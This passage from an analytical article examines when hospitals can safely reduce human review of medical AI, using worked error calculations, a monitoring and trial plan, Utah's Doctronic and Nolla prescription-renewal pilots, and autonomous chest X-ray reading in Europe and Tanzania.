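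The harms can also fall mainly on one group of patients. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* (Shao, Scheideman and colleagues, 2026) notes that software for diabetic eye disease performs worse in diverse populations if its developers trained it mostly on images from white patients. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 patients belong to a group that was underrepresented in the training images, and 60 of them have the disease. The AI misses 30 of the 60, compared with 70 of the 540 other patients with the disease. If the AI's confidence is no lower for this group, only about 6 of the 30 missed cases reach the reviewer, and she finds about 2. She would find 9 if she read the images of everyone in the group. The total for the whole service would still look good, so a hospital has to calculate results separately for each group.

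One remedy is to choose cases by how much harm a mistake could do, regardless of the software's confidence. A clinic might review every decision about a drug that can cause severe bleeding, and every decision about a group of patients for whom nobody has tested the AI properly. A random audit also helps. It does little for patients directly, but 500 audited decisions would contain about 25 of the AI's errors, including some it made with confidence.

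### A monitoring plan

The numbers in such a calculation go out of date whenever the software, the staff or the patients change, so a hospital has to keep measuring them. To do this, it should save each AI output, with its confidence score and software version, before the reviewer opens the case. Without the version, it couldn't tell whether a fall in overrides followed an update.

When the reviewer overrides an output, she should record why. The most useful reason is that she knew something that wasn't in the record, because the hospital may be able to give the AI that information in future. Since clinicians often click a reason without much thought, someone should compare a sample of the reasons with the patients' records.

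The hospital then has to follow up patients whether the reviewer accepted or rejected their AI output. In the starting case, she rejects 330 outputs and accepts 9,670, including 270 that are wrong. If the hospital followed up only the rejections, it would miss those 270 errors. It could instead follow up all 330 rejections and a random sample of 500 acceptances, which would include about 14 errors, and scale up the sample's error count to estimate the total among all acceptances.

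To compare these results with AI alone, the hospital can omit the review for a random share of low-risk cases, with an ethics committee's approval. It should tell patients about the trial and let them insist on a human reviewer. The rules for stopping the trial should be written before it starts and applied by people who do not run the service. For example, the hospital might pause the trial after any death or serious injury that a reviewer would probably have prevented. It might restore the reviews if unreviewed patients do clearly worse, and end them if reviewed patients do clearly worse. The committee should decide in advance how often to check the results, and require stronger evidence to stop the trial at early checks. If it checked every week and stopped at the first statistically significant difference, it would eventually find one by chance.

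Such a trial has to be large. The hypothetical service would need about 3,900 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall in total errors from 5.0 to 3.7 per cent. For the same chance of detecting the fall in missed disease, from 1.0 to 0.8 per cent of patients, it would need about 35,000 in each group. Missed disease is the most important harm, and most hospitals would have to pool their results to measure it.

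### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot that removes a human check in stages. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 long-term drugs. The AI cannot start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled drugs. The patient proves her identity and photographs the bottle or its label. The software then compares the prescription with the dispensing records in the Surescripts network and asks her about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. It either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

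The stages appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Utah has since approved a similar pilot by Nolla Health, in which AI prescribes creams and gels for acne. The table includes Nolla's stages as reported in HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

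| | Doctor reviews before release | Doctor reviews every case afterwards | Continuing review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10 per cent of renewals, monthly |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly | At least 10 per cent, monthly |

Press accounts describe Doctronic's stages differently from the agreement. Fortune (2026) and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* report that doctors will review the first 250 renewals in each drug category, which would mean many more reviews before release.

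The thresholds are numbers of patients, not levels of performance. Doctronic has to report how often doctors agree with the AI, how often the AI approves a request and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy, but the agreement doesn't set a pass mark for any of these. The numbers are also too small to rule out rare harm. If no serious injury occurred among 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent. If none occurred among all 1,250, it could still be as high as 0.24 per cent, or 48 injuries among 20,000 patients. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of people might use the service in its first year.

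Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the rest, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal 97 per cent of the time. Doctors thought the AI had been too cautious in 31 per cent of the clinical cases it escalated.

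Of every 100 renewal requests, the AI approved 72, and the first doctor questioned six or seven of these. The second doctor shared the concern about roughly two of those. If the second doctor was right, the check delayed about two acceptable renewals for each doubtful one it stopped. The check may still have been worthwhile, because a dangerous renewal could do far more harm than a short wait.

The 97 per cent figure is biased in the AI's favour, because a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had doubts, and that review could only raise the score. A fairer test would also send some approved renewals to a second doctor. Both doctors relied on information that the AI had gathered, so neither could notice a symptom the AI had failed to ask about.

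These are company figures from a small sample, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The company's proposal also cites a 99.2 per cent match between the AI's treatment plans and those of clinicians. That figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, not renewals, and the study's authors include both of Doctronic's founders. The state has begun an independent review.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its web page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents from the company or the public. It also had no strong evidence of benefit, because it had left most measures of benefit to later stages. Seven months in, according to Fierce Healthcare, doctors were still reviewing every renewal before release. The pilot therefore has not yet shown what happens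 when this check is removed.

### The argument over Utah's check

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which says it learned of the agreement only afterwards, asked the state to suspend the pilot. In a letter quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*, the board argues that every renewal requires a clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, without which patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe and effective. The state kept the pilot going but said it could change or cancel it if the AI missed its safety benchmarks (Utah Department of Commerce, *Medical Board Doctronic Response*, 2026).

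The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) argues that a safety analysis has to count the harm that easier prescription renewal prevents. It cites an estimate that about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. It also points out that busy clinics often renew prescriptions with little individual review, and that pharmacists in most states can already give a short emergency supply from dispensing records alone.

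This is a fair argument for the AI service, but a much weaker one for removing the doctor's review. Patients have had easier renewals since January with the review in place. The case for removing the review depends on how long it makes patients wait and how many miss doses as a result. Doctronic told Fortune that the process, from start to finish, almost always takes less than 30 minutes. Under the agreement, however, the time from request to pharmacy becomes a benchmark only in the third stage, when doctors no longer review renewals before release. Unless the company also reports times from the earlier stages, nobody will know how much time the change saved.

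The memorandum also recommends keeping doctors involved where a mistake could do the most damage. Patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban or the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel would first answer questions about bleeding, recent drugs and planned operations, and any case with a worrying answer would go to a doctor. These patients would have to see a doctor after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. The memorandum proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. HealthDay reports that the state dropped two drugs from the list.

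The newer pilots put more oversight outside the company. A physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews at Nolla. August AI, which renews prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, which plans pelvic-floor exercises, need the regulators' written approval before they reduce human oversight. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, also reports the use of outside evaluators. Requiring written approval is a better safeguard than reducing oversight after a fixed number of patients, as long as the regulators decide what results they will accept before seeing them.

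### Chest X-rays without a human reader

Some chest X-ray software also works without a human check. Oxipit's ChestLink has had European certification since 2022 to report X-rays it classifies as normal with no radiologist involved, while a radiologist reads the rest. Because this is selective review, its safety depends on how many of the X-rays released as normal were actually abnormal. A low error rate across all X-rays would not show this, because most of them may be easy. Radiologists would have to read a random sample of the released images without knowing the software's result.

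In Tanzania, tuberculosis programmes use software to read chest X-rays where radiologists are scarce. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes how patients there may get a result that leads to further tests, or to none, without any clinician looking at the image. In an early Tanzanian evaluation, the software gave a randomly chosen patient with tuberculosis a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it about 84 per cent of the time. That figure doesn't show how many patients with tuberculosis the software would miss, which depends on where the clinic sets the threshold for further tests.

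These programmes often had nobody to perform a check, so they did not remove one in stages. Each hour of review by the few radiologists available would displace a lot of other care. But a missed case can infect other people, so it counts for more than the harm to the patient alone. Such a programme might have a radiologist in another city read a random sample of the images, which would reveal a fault in the software without delaying everyone's result.

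### Reasons to keep a less accurate check

A hospital might reasonably keep a check that makes its decisions slightly worse on average, partly because the average may leave out very rare, very serious errors. With the AI's errors halved, the hypothetical check had a net benefit of −173 points per 10,000 decisions. If a death counts as 1,000 points, preventing one death in every 58,000 decisions would bring the net benefit to zero. A year's data from one hospital could easily contain no such case, so the hospital could not tell from its own records whether the reviewer prevents these deaths. The calculation must also include deaths that reviewers cause, which are just as hard to count.

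Software can also repeat a mistake on thousands of patients before anyone notices, for instance after a faulty update. A reviewer who reads every output has a good chance of spotting the pattern, but a random audit could do so with much less work. If a fault affected one output in ten, a daily sample of 20 would include at least one bad output on 88 per cent of days, though the auditor would still have to recognise it.

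Accountability is another reason. Brown and Yamoah argue that without a clinician who endorses the output, the patient may have no recourse, and they want patients to be able to have a human override the AI. For example, Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewal decisions.

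That proposal would make the company answerable without requiring a doctor to read each renewal. A clinician's name on a decision doesn't mean that she made it. Nolla's prescriptions will carry a clinician's name even after the company stops having a clinician review each one before release. The need for accountability is therefore a strong argument for making someone legally responsible and giving patients a way to appeal, but a weaker one for checking every case.

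Patients may also simply want a person to check. Shao and colleagues cite an international survey in which adults preferred AI that could explain its decisions and had a physician overseeing it. In some surveys, patients had more trust in doctors who use AI, and in others they had less. In one study, patients could not reliably tell AI answers from doctors' answers, and they rated inaccurate AI advice about as highly as the doctors' advice, or higher.

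A general preference for oversight doesn't show what people would choose if they knew that the check delayed their treatment or made a wrong decision slightly more likely. A clinic could tell patients about both effects and let them decide. Doctronic's patients can already ask for a human doctor at any point. Keeping that option after routine review ends would let patients who value a second look get one without making the others wait.
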